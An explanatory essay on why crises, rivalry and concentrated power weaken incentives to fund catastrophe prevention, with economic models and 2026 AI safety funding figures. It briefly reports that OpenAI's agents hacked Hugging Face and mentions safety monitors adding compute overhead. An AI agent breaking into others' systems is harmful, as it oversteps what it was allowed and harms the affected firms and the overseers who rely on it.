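# How crises and concentrated power reduce the incentive to fund safety work

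## What gives a powerful actor a reason to pay for safety

Governments, companies and wealthy donors pay for most of the work that makes catastrophes less likely, from reactor inspections and vaccine research to the testing of new AI systems before release. Their reasons for paying can weaken when a government runs short of money or faces a more urgent emergency, when a company falls behind a rival, or when a ruler comes to expect that others will suffer the harm. The work may then shrink while the danger stays the same or grows. AI is the main present-day example, but pandemics, nuclear weapons and industrial accidents provide a much longer record.

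Safety work is research, testing, monitoring, regulation and preparation meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe or the harm it would do. A powerful actor is a government, company, ruler or donor whose decision alone noticeably changes how much safety work gets done. Its capacity to pay is the money and staff it could put into safety work. Its willingness to pay is the most it would give up for a given reduction in risk.

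Economists measure how much people are willing to pay for safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain that US agencies ask people directly, or look at what people spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8m per "statistical life", which means that an average person would give up about $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying.

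In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's whole future, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "risk factor" to mean a state of affairs that raises the chance of catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. His leading example is war between great powers, which need not end civilisation but makes many of the routes to that end more likely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "risk amplifiers" for much the same idea in AI, and their list includes races between developers, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. A weaker incentive to fund safety is also a risk factor because, although it hurts nobody directly, it leads people to do less of the testing and preparation that would have kept the danger down.

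### A rule for the next dollar

In simplified form, an actor decides about safety spending one unit of money at a time. It pays the next unit while

−δ′(x)·B + P ≥ λ

Here x is what the actor has spent so far, and δ(x) is the chance of catastrophe after that spending. δ′(x) is the change in that chance from one more unit of spending. It is negative because spending lowers the chance, so −δ′(x) is positive. B, the loss borne, is the part of the catastrophe's harm that falls on the actor who decides. The product −δ′(x)·B is the amount by which the next unit reduces the actor's expected loss. P is the penalty that others would impose for not paying, such as a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers. λ is what the same money would be worth in its best other use.

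Suppose the next $1m spent on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and that the money is worth exactly $1m elsewhere. An actor that would lose $200bn in the catastrophe values the cut at $2m, so it pays. An actor that would lose only $50bn values the cut at $0.5m, so it doesn't pay unless it faces a penalty of at least $0.5m for refusing. Without a penalty, the spending breaks even for an actor that would lose $100bn.

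The first dollars usually buy more safety than later ones, so an actor eventually stops spending. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 10% and falls as δ(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/10), where x is safety spending in billions of dollars, so that the first $1m buys the same 1-in-100,000 cut as before. With no penalty, an actor with $200bn at stake spends about $6.9bn, and one with $400bn at stake spends about $13.9bn. An actor with $50bn at stake spends nothing. Past a certain point, then, a weaker incentive can eliminate a safety budget rather than gradually reduce it.

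Real projects are less divisible than this. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a US network to look for new pathogens in wastewater would cost $18.4bn to establish and $10.4bn a year to run. Spending only the first $1m would detect nothing, so the comparison has to cover the whole sum. Also, no one can observe δ′ for an event that has never happened. The rule is useful for predicting whether a change in the world makes an actor more or less willing to pay for safety, but much less useful for predicting amounts.

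### Why safety is short of money even in good times

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay. A lower chance of a global pandemic is close to a pure public good, because no country can exclude its neighbours from the benefit and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's.

The curve above shows how far spending can fall short when companies decide separately. Ten companies with $50bn each at risk stand to lose $500bn together, and would jointly do best to spend about $16bn on prevention. Deciding separately, none of them spends anything. Larger individual stakes close only part of the gap. Two companies with $200bn each at risk would jointly do best to spend $13.9bn, but once either has spent $6.9bn, another dollar is no longer worth it to either company alone. The total stays at $6.9bn, and each company would prefer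 the other to pay it.

Shulman and Thornley make a rough estimate of whether safety spending is worthwhile for the United States. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400bn over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7m a life, the bottom of the official range, and with a steep discount because the benefit comes late, they value the saving at $646bn, or about $1.60 for every dollar spent. They then consider a measure that achieves the same reduction for $1tn. On these figures, the United States would be wrong to fund it alone, but a coalition of countries that shared the cost would gain more than it spent.

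The argument depends heavily on the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Their argument from Covid-19 is firmer because it starts from something that happened. They cite an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16tn. On that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32bn a year, which is more than their pandemic measures cost.

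If they are even roughly right, free-riding between countries cannot fully explain the shortfall, since the package would repay the United States on its own. Part of the cause must be domestic, most likely that B in the rule is the loss to whoever decides. An official who cuts a preparedness budget bears a tiny share of what 330 million citizens would lose, and may well have left office by the time anyone finds out.

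Some actors still have reason to pay for safety work. Some of this work protects the party that funds it. For example, a developer whose AI system breaks into another firm's computers faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has its own reasons to test and monitor its systems. Donors often pay even though they have almost no private loss at stake. The rule covers them only if B includes harm to other people that the donor cares about. Whose harm to include is a moral question. If someone counts every future generation, B becomes so large that almost any sacrifice today looks worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could sustain a policy based on that premise.

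### How a changed world can stop the spending

Start again with the actor that would lose $200bn. Any one of several changes is enough to end its spending.

| Situation | Next $1m of safety is worth | Same $1m is worth elsewhere | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $200bn, no penalty | $2m | $1m | Yes |
| Dearer money: a crisis triples the value of cash | $2m | $3m | No |
| Lower perceived benefit: the actor now expects a cut of 1 in 400,000 | $0.5m | $1m | No |
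| Smaller loss borne: only $50bn falls on the actor | $0.5m | $1m | No |
| Loss of $50bn, with a penalty of $0.6m for not paying | $1.1m | $1m | Yes |
| Loss of $50bn, and the penalty weakens to $0.3m | $0.8m | $1m | No |

The row on perceived benefit matters because an actor decides based on its belief about δ, which can be wrong. Shulman and Thornley point to a "winner's curse" in AI, where, other things equal, the developers that most underestimate the danger of a system are the most likely to deploy it.

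A funder can also disappear even if none of these numbers change. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made small AI safety grants, gave around $5–6m a year through 2024 and closed in August 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its departing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over certain kinds of grants. In this case, successors took over the remaining money, about $3.7m.

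All of this concerns an actor's willingness to spend on safety. Capacity sets the upper limit, so an actor spends what the rule recommends or what it can manage, whichever is less. OpenAI's newest monitoring system, for example, adds about 20% compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% applies to the model activity being monitored, and is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or staff. If a rival's launch persuaded OpenAI to switch the monitors off, its willingness would have fallen, but it would have the same capacity as before because it would still own all its chips.

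The opposite case would be a foundation that lost its staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) names staff time as the main limit on what the foundation can achieve. A recruiting post for its AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that one new grantmaker would probably move more than $30m in their first year. Recruiters have some reason to exaggerate the job's impact, but if several grantmakers left, millions would still go unspent even though the foundation wanted to give them away.

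Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, another foundation, at one point announced $20m a year for AI safety. The giving seems never to have happened, and the figure is no longer on the fund's website. The fund may have lost interest or lacked the means, and it can be hard to tell which from outside.

### Who pays for AI safety work in 2026

Money for safety work comes from foundations and individual donors, from governments, and from the companies that build the most capable AI models. Only the giving by foundations and individual donors is easy to add up. The funders in Manifund's main table gave about $0.57bn in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85bn in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Some grants appear twice because funders also give to one another. Several entries are estimates, including $250m for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.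 By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety. Still, funding has grown. Coefficient Giving's own commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1bn in 2026.

Government spending on AI safety is harder to count because budgets combine it with related causes. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120m (about $160m) for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026) calls the institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating such models. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed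 AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415m for security programmes in the same announcement, but £130m of that went to cyber defence and £165m to biosecurity.

Some funders already pool their money, which is the textbook remedy for underfunding of a public good. The institute's Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, had over £27m available in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6m of this, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The coalition also includes Microsoft, foreign public bodies and others. The pooled money is a small share of the year's funding.

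The available figures for developers are mostly in staff and computing power, so any overall total is a guess. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks its researchers logged on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The starting point was low across the industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) compared the companies' investment in safety roles to a "rounding error" beside their spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count behind that column as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. There is no settled definition of safety staff, and the count leaves out computing costs. Even at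 an assumed $1m each, those 373 people would cost under $0.4bn a year. R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending at $9.74bn in the first half of 2026, more than five times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in the whole year.

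## When a crisis leaves people too poor to value safety

A person with a comfortable income can pay for a safer car by eating out less, but after losing half that income would have to cut back on rent or food to buy it. Economists use a number called risk aversion, written θ, to measure how quickly money becomes more important as people get poorer. At θ = 2, a common assumption, halving someone's consumption makes each remaining dollar matter four times as much.

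Suppose someone consumes $56,000 a year and would give up about $250,000 for an extra year of life. If consumption halves and θ is 2, that sum falls to about $49,000. Part of the drop occurs because life is a little less enjoyable, but most of it occurs because each dollar is now harder to give up. Safety is a luxury in the economist's sense, because people cut back on it by a larger proportion than their income falls. In this example, income falls by half and the value of safety falls by four-fifths.

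### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. In the model, a typical person splits income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and then faces a single chance of extinction, δ(x). Survivors go on to a future life worth V, which the person discounts by a factor β because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

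u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. Moving one unit of money from consumption to safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction from the last unit consumed. In the earlier rule for the next dollar, u′(c) takes the place of λ and β·V that of B. With no penalty, the person keeps moving money until

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

A slump raises u′(c), so spending that used to be worthwhile no longer is.

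In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, at most half of which safety spending could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values an average American's remaining life at $10m, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. With θ = 2, he calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in every year of the decade, or 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%.

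The best level is zero if even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξ·T·WTP < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years of spending. WTP is what it would be worth to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. By the time the danger arrives, a 40-year-old has about 30 years left, worth roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting. The removable risk is half of 1%, so WTP is 0.6. The left-hand side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above 1. If safety work were only a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6 and the best level of spending would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending reduces it, and about a third of them gave zero.

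However, the baseline equation appears to count the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the satisfaction lost in only one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, while eliminating all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years. Counting the cost of all ten years reduces the 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending is then zero even in good times. Intuitively, spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, when removing all of it is worth just 0.6 years of GDP.

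This doesn't show that AI safety is poor value, because Jones's assumption about its price is very pessimistic. On that assumption, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or roughly $10tn. Shulman and Thornley expect a cut of that size, across several kinds of catastrophe, to cost less than $400bn. Slides Jones presented in August 2025 end with a more modest figure of about $100bn a year, or a third of 1% of GDP.

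### How deep would a slump have to be?

Jones doesn't apply the zero-spending condition to a slump, but the calculation is short. Suppose income falls by a fraction f during the decade of spending and then recovers fully. The future life at stake is still worth V. With θ = 2, however, the amount of money people would give up to protect it shrinks with the square of their income. Starting from Jones's value of 3, spending reaches zero when

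3·(1 − f)² = 1, so f = 1 − 1/√3 ≈ 42%

Jones's condition uses an approximation. Without it, the starting value is about 4.2 and the fall needed is about 51%.

More generally, if the first dollar of safety is worth R dollars in normal times, spending ends when the fall reaches 1 − R^(−1/θ). The accounting problem makes an R of 3 hard to defend. Shulman and Thornley's package returns about $1.60 per dollar, so a temporary fall of 21% would make the package as a whole not worth buying.

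A smaller fall has the same effect if it is permanent, because people value each dollar more today and also have a poorer future to protect. How much this matters depends on how much more people value a year of life than a year's consumption. The table is based on the assumption that a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption (180 years of consumption divided by 40 years of life).

| Value of $1 of safety in normal times | Risk aversion θ | Temporary fall that ends spending | Permanent fall that ends spending |
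|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 2 | 42% | 38% |
| $1.60 | 2 | 21% | 19% |
| $3.00 | 0.8 | 75% | 66% |
| $1.60 | 0.8 | 44% | 37% |

The lower rows are there because θ may be well below 2. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2025) cites studies of how the value people put on their own safety changes with income. A 10% rise in income goes with a rise of about 5–10% in that value, which implies a θ of 0.3 to 0.8. If that's right, safety isn't a luxury, and people who get poorer spend less on it but not disproportionately less.

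Even with θ = 2, an ordinary recession should do little damage. US output fell by about 4% in the recession that began in 2007. A fall of that size makes a dollar about 9% more valuable, so a programme that returned $1.60 per dollar would still return about $1.47. A slump like the Depression of the 1930s, when US output fell by more than a quarter, would do much more damage. National averages also hide uneven losses. Most people keep their jobs and lose little, while some households lose most of their income and some firms can no longer borrow.

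The exact point at which spending hits zero shouldn't be taken too seriously either. There is such a point only because Jones's curve gives the first dollar a limited return. If the first few dollars bought an enormous amount of safety, spending would shrink in a slump but never reach zero.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

If people spend less on safety as they get poorer, they should spend more as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask what this would mean for a society whose technology keeps making it both richer and more capable of destroying itself. In their model, the yearly chance of catastrophe is

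δ = δ̄·A^α·k^β

The variable A is the level of technology, which also sets how much the society could consume. The variable k is the share of that potential consumption the society enjoys. The society gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning a risky production method or by paying for pandemic detection. The constants δ̄, α and β set how dangerous technology is and how well these sacrifices work.

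At first the society is so poor that giving up any consumption would hurt too much, so it consumes all it can and risk rises with technology. Later, extra consumption adds little and the future is worth more, so the society starts to give up consumption for safety and risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country develops. In their illustration, risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose several of the illustration's settings for clarity, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

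In this model, long-run survival again depends on θ, because risk falls fast enough to make it possible only if θ is above 1. Otherwise, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain, however rich the society gets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, citing macroeconomic estimates, whereas Lashkari's range lies entirely below 1. The studies behind Lashkari's range deserve more weight on this question because they directly measure what people will pay to avoid dying.

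In such a world, the effect of a depression depends on whether the society has started making sacrifices for safety. If it hasn't, there are none to cut, and a temporary setback that reduced A would even lower risk for a while. Once the sacrifices have begun, a setback raises risk. With the settings in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, their formulas imply that a temporary 30% fall in A would raise the yearly risk by about 7%. That calculation assumes income and technology fall together, but a depression that lowers people's incomes doesn't erase their knowledge of how to engineer a virus. If income falls by 30% and the dangerous technology stays, the same reasoning gives a rise of about 15%.

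Lost time also lowers the chance of long-run survival. In one illustration, skipping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the society spends less time in a dangerous state before it becomes rich enough to fix it. Ten years stuck at today's level would lower the chance by about the same amount. A permanent loss of income affects safety policy much as a proportional increase in the society's impatience would.

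A slump could still make the world safer if most of the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than living with existing ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stopping development altogether would be safest in that case. But in the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that when some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. For AI, much would depend on what companies cut first. A crash could reduce risk if it halved spending on more powerful models and left safety teams alone, but would increase risk if it did the reverse.

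### Is wealth really what limits spending?

Both models assume that someone chooses the best level of safety spending for society. Actual spending is far below that level, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." The $1.85bn that the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026 is about 0.006% of US GDP, and less than 2% of Jones's more modest figure of $100bn. If a country should spend $100bn but spends $2bn, a crisis that halves the ideal amount needn't change the actual amount.

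Asteroids are a useful comparison because the danger is well understood and few people object to dealing with it. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of US adults opposed the work. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, estimates that the US planetary defence programme roughly halved the risk from asteroids for at most $3bn. Over ten years, that cut an American's chance of dying in a devastating strike by about 1.2 in 100,000. The spending is therefore justified if an American life is valued at about $0.75m, a tenth of the benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones. The calculation relies on rough guesses about how much the programme achieved. Still, poverty can't explain why the United States, one of the richest countries in the world, spends so little. Chevalier also notes that the 2026 budgets kept planetary defence money while cutting spending on AI risk, so a government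 can cut safety work without being any poorer.

However, safety spending that is already too low can still fall in a slump. The actor in the previous section that stood to lose $200bn stopped at $6.9bn of safety spending, even if society wanted much more. If a recession makes its money 9% more valuable to it, it cuts that spending to about $6.1bn, and if its money doubles in value, it spends nothing on safety. The gap between actual and ideal spending protects against cuts only when something other than cost was limiting spending, such as a shortage of qualified staff.

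Wealth may also fail to make people safer. One reader of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* worried that competition between countries could change the conclusions of its growth model. A government that fears conquest may pay for dangerous weapons however rich it is. The United States and the Soviet Union built their largest nuclear arsenals during decades of rising prosperity. But poverty can make the problem worse. Chevalier warns that if rich countries slow AI development for safety, countries with more to gain from immediate growth may take bigger risks. A worldwide depression would put more countries in that position.

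### What happens in real slumps

The evidence from recessions covers public opinion, companies and government agencies. It shows whether people and organisations neglect safety when money is tight, though none of it concerns extinction.

Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, compared US states and counties as unemployment rose by different amounts. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, they also became less likely to believe that warming was happening and less supportive of policies against it. In California, people in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to name the environment as the most important policy issue.

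The luxury explanation doesn't easily account for the change in beliefs. Losing income should make people less willing to pay to stop global warming, but it gives them no reason to doubt that it exists. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017), in *Public Opinion on Climate Change*, followed the same Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found little connection between their changing views and their economic circumstances. As an explanation, the researchers gave more weight to what political leaders were saying. Their result is a reason for caution because tracking individuals rules out some explanations that comparing places can't.

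Companies provide better evidence. A company has no consumption to protect, but when it can't borrow, each dollar it holds becomes more valuable because it may need that dollar for wages or debt payments. Postponing maintenance and training is tempting because it saves money immediately and usually doesn't cause an accident that year. A firm close to bankruptcy may also gamble because its owners have little left to lose.

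*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Poor management could explain some of this, since a badly run airline may lose money and also neglect its planes.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of management. They used injury records from American workplaces and looked for changes in a firm's cash that had little to do with how well it was run. Injury rates rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and dropped after firms received unexpected cash. That drop is hard to attribute to management, so it supports the idea that a shortage of cash was itself causing injuries. They also found that firms with more injuries were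 worth substantially less, so cutting safety spending may have cost shareholders money too.

This suggests watching AI developers' access to capital as well as the state of the economy. A developer that has to raise billions of dollars to keep training models could come under pressure in a stock market crash even if the rest of the country was doing well. Workplace injuries are far more familiar than an AI catastrophe. They happen every year, and employers pay for many of them through insurance and compensation. If firms cut back on preventing those injuries, they have even less reason to keep funding work to prevent a disaster they have never seen.

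Public health agencies also lost staff and funding after the 2008 financial crisis. Weber, Ungar, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Hollowed-Out Public Health System Faces More Cuts Amid Virus*, reported that at least 38,000 state and local public health jobs in the United States had disappeared since that recession. Between 2010 and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, spending per person fell by 16% at state health departments and by 18% at local ones.

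At first, the cuts probably had more to do with a lack of money than a lack of will. Almost every US state has to balance its budget, so a fall in tax revenue forces cuts even to programmes that officials still value. But lower income can't have been the only reason, because many of the jobs never returned over the following decade, even as the economy recovered and tax revenue grew. When the pandemic began, health departments still had fewer staff than before the crash.

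## When another emergency competes for money and attention

A war or an epidemic gives a government a new use for its money, even if the country is as rich as before. Whether the government should spend less on preventing other disasters depends on what the new threat would do to people. Preventing a second disaster can become more valuable if the new threat would leave people alive but poorer, but it becomes less valuable if the threat would probably kill them.

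### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine a society that consumes 1 unit today and expects to consume 1 unit at a later date. It faces two catastrophes, each of which is certain to halve consumption at the later date unless society averts it. If both strike, only a quarter is left. To avert a catastrophe, society must give up a fraction w of its consumption at both dates. Risk aversion θ is 2, so the satisfaction from consuming C is −1/C, which drops faster as C shrinks.

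Suppose only one catastrophe threatens. Doing nothing gives a total of −1 − 2 = −3, and averting it gives −2/(1 − w). These are equal when w is a third, so society would give up as much as 33% of its consumption. If the other catastrophe is also coming, doing nothing gives −1 − 4 = −5, and averting one of the two gives −3/(1 − w). Society would then give up as much as 40%, because another loss hurts people more when they are going to be poor anyway.

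Averting either catastrophe is worth 40%, but averting both is worth 60% rather than 80%, because each sacrifice makes the next one harder to bear. Averting both can therefore be wrong even when each looks worthwhile separately. Suppose each costs 35%. Averting one raises the total from −5 to −4.62, but averting both raises it only to −4.73. Once society is safe from one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 33% of what remains, and it still costs 35%.

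A second threat raises the value of averting the first only if θ is above 1. The second threat leaves people with less to lose, but it also makes each lost unit hurt more. At θ = 1 these effects cancel, and below 1 the smaller stake matters more. The same calculation with other values of θ gives:

| Risk aversion θ | Averting one, if it is the only threat | Averting one, if a second looms | Averting both |
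|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 60% |

This example is about losing consumption, so the estimates of θ that Martin and Pindyck take from finance and macroeconomics, which are 2 or more, are more relevant than Lashkari's range of 0.3 to 0.8. Lashkari's range would put society near the top row, but it comes from what people pay to avoid dying.

Martin and Pindyck also try rough numbers for seven threats: a mega-virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The separate values of averting each threat add up to 46% of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth only 34%. With θ at 2, society does best to avert five and accept the risk of climate catastrophe and earthquakes, even though averting either one alone would be worth more than it cost. With θ at 4, society does best to avert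 the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They describe the inputs as speculative, so the results are not a sound basis for choosing a budget.

This kind of crowding out requires very expensive projects, or a great many smaller ones. Martin and Pindyck assume that averting each of the seven catastrophes would cost 1–4% of consumption permanently. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about 0.13% of GDP a year, far too little to make other programmes noticeably harder to afford. The competing emergency must also be enormous. A war, like a slump, would have to reduce everyone's consumption by about a fifth, with θ at 2, before that package stopped being worth its cost.

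### When something else may kill you first

A person who is likely to die of one disease gains less from avoiding another. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) use this in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* to argue that health programmes do more good than their direct results suggest. A vaccine against one disease, for example, gives people more reason to protect themselves against others. By the same logic, a new danger gives people less reason to guard against the dangers they already faced.

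Two studies support the idea. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), an earlier version of the work, examined the United Nations' childhood immunisation programme and found spillovers between causes of death that had no medical connection, which suggests that families changed their behaviour. Oster's *HIV and Sexual Behavior Change* estimated how much people in Africa changed their sexual behaviour in response to HIV. The response was small on average, but larger among richer people and among those who faced less danger from other causes of death. Both results concern risks that people see around them every year, so they are weaker evidence about how a government would treat a catastrophe that has never happened.

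Dow and colleagues also claimed that people should try to equalise their risks from different causes, because it is wasteful to guard against anything but the most immediate danger. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, shows that this fails when nobody knows when each danger will strike. If each cause of death has a constant yearly risk h, then

life expectancy = 1/(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

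Reducing any of these risks, even one of the smaller ones, lengthens life. Chang also points out that people have to pay for a longer life out of the same wealth. Someone who expects to live longer may therefore spend less on some kinds of prevention.

People facing death sometimes spend more on safety. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Money is of little use to someone who will probably die, so a patient with a fatal disease may reasonably spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure. The patient has much less reason to buy protection against other risks, since that protection is wasted if the disease kills them. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that, under reasonable assumptions, a large background risk of death substantially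 reduces what people will pay to lower another risk, while a small one has almost no effect.

### A society that expects nuclear war

Many threats would both kill people and make the survivors poorer. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) combines economic disasters, which reduce everyone's consumption, with pandemics, which kill some people and leave the rest as well off as before. In its lower-risk version, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With θ at 3, society would permanently give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics. About 40% of that willingness to pay comes from the economic threat, without which society would give up closer to 6%.

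That increase depends on how they value a death. They treat it as equivalent to a huge percentage cut in consumption, which hurts more if the person was already poor. In Jones's model, a person who dies loses the satisfaction the rest of life would have brought, and a poorer life brings less. Under his approach, the prospect of a poorer future would reduce what people would pay to prevent a pandemic. The economic threat clearly raises the value of preventing further economic losses when θ is above 1, but its effect on the value of saving lives is much less certain.

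Martin and Pindyck assume that each person's chance of dying is low, and they don't model two threats that both kill. Chang's formula is a better guide when a second threat would probably be fatal.

Suppose a society expects a nuclear war in five years on average, a risk of roughly 20% a year. Without the war, a typical person would live another 40 years if not for a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic. In peacetime, removing the pandemic risk adds about 18 months to that person's life expectancy. If they also face a war that would certainly kill them, it adds about a week, because they have less time in which to catch the disease and fewer years to gain by escaping it.

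Slow projects lose the most value. A research programme that needs ten years to produce results has only a 14% chance of finishing before the war. Monitoring that could catch an outbreak next month keeps more of its value. The society's best investment is to make the war less likely. Halving the yearly risk of war would raise life expectancy from 4.4 to 8 years, and would also make removing the pandemic risk worth about three weeks of life instead of one. Similarly, people who expect AI to kill everyone within a few years have a strong reason to work on AI and little reason to pay for a 20-year programme against asteroids.

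The answer changes if most people expect to survive. Suppose the war would spare a country's people but halve their consumption by wrecking trade. With θ at 2, averting a second disaster that would halve it again becomes worth 40% of consumption instead of 33%. A crop failure would be far more dangerous in a country that had already lost half its income. Two governments that accept the same forecast of war could therefore reasonably choose opposite budgets, depending on whether they expect to be targets. Food stores and backup power would be useful to both, because they help with several kinds of disaster.

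### Does one worry push out another?

Few people work through calculations like these. Psychologists have suggested a simpler process, the "finite pool of worry", in which people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. This could reduce support for preventing a danger even when the new emergency had made prevention more valuable. Reynolds (2021) cites the drop in climate concern after the 2008 financial crisis, but a recession is a poor test because it changes people's incomes as well as what they worry about.

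Covid-19 was a better test because it arrived suddenly and had little to do with most other threats. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) compared Twitter posts about climate change from 2019 to 2021 with Covid-19 cases and deaths. People posted less about climate change when cases and deaths were higher, both from day to day and from year to year. Smirnov and Hsieh read this as support for a finite pool of worry.

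Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), however, found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen during the pandemic. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, they surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after the first wave. Respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) measured attention and worry separately. As Covid-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but were no less worried about them.

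These findings are compatible because a person can stop posting about climate change for a month and still give the same answer when a researcher asks how serious it is. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, a later analysis of nearly 24 million posts, also notes that survey research fits a limit on attention better than a limit on worry. The survey evidence deserves more weight on worry because researchers asked people about it directly, and Evensen and colleagues followed the same people over time.

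It may not apply to every danger. British people had been hearing about climate change for decades, and many had settled views on it. Fewer people have firm opinions about engineered pandemics or losing control of an AI system, so an emergency might displace those concerns more easily, though none of these studies tested that.

Another emergency can set back AI safety work even if the government is as worried about AI as before, because ministers and the officials who write regulations have limited time. For example, a war can cause a bill on AI testing to miss its place in the parliamentary timetable.

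### How Britain paid for defence with its aid budget

People can become more worried about Russia without becoming less worried about disease, but a government can't spend the same pound on both. Britain's decision to move money from aid to defence shows how safety work can lose funding without anyone concluding that the danger has fallen.

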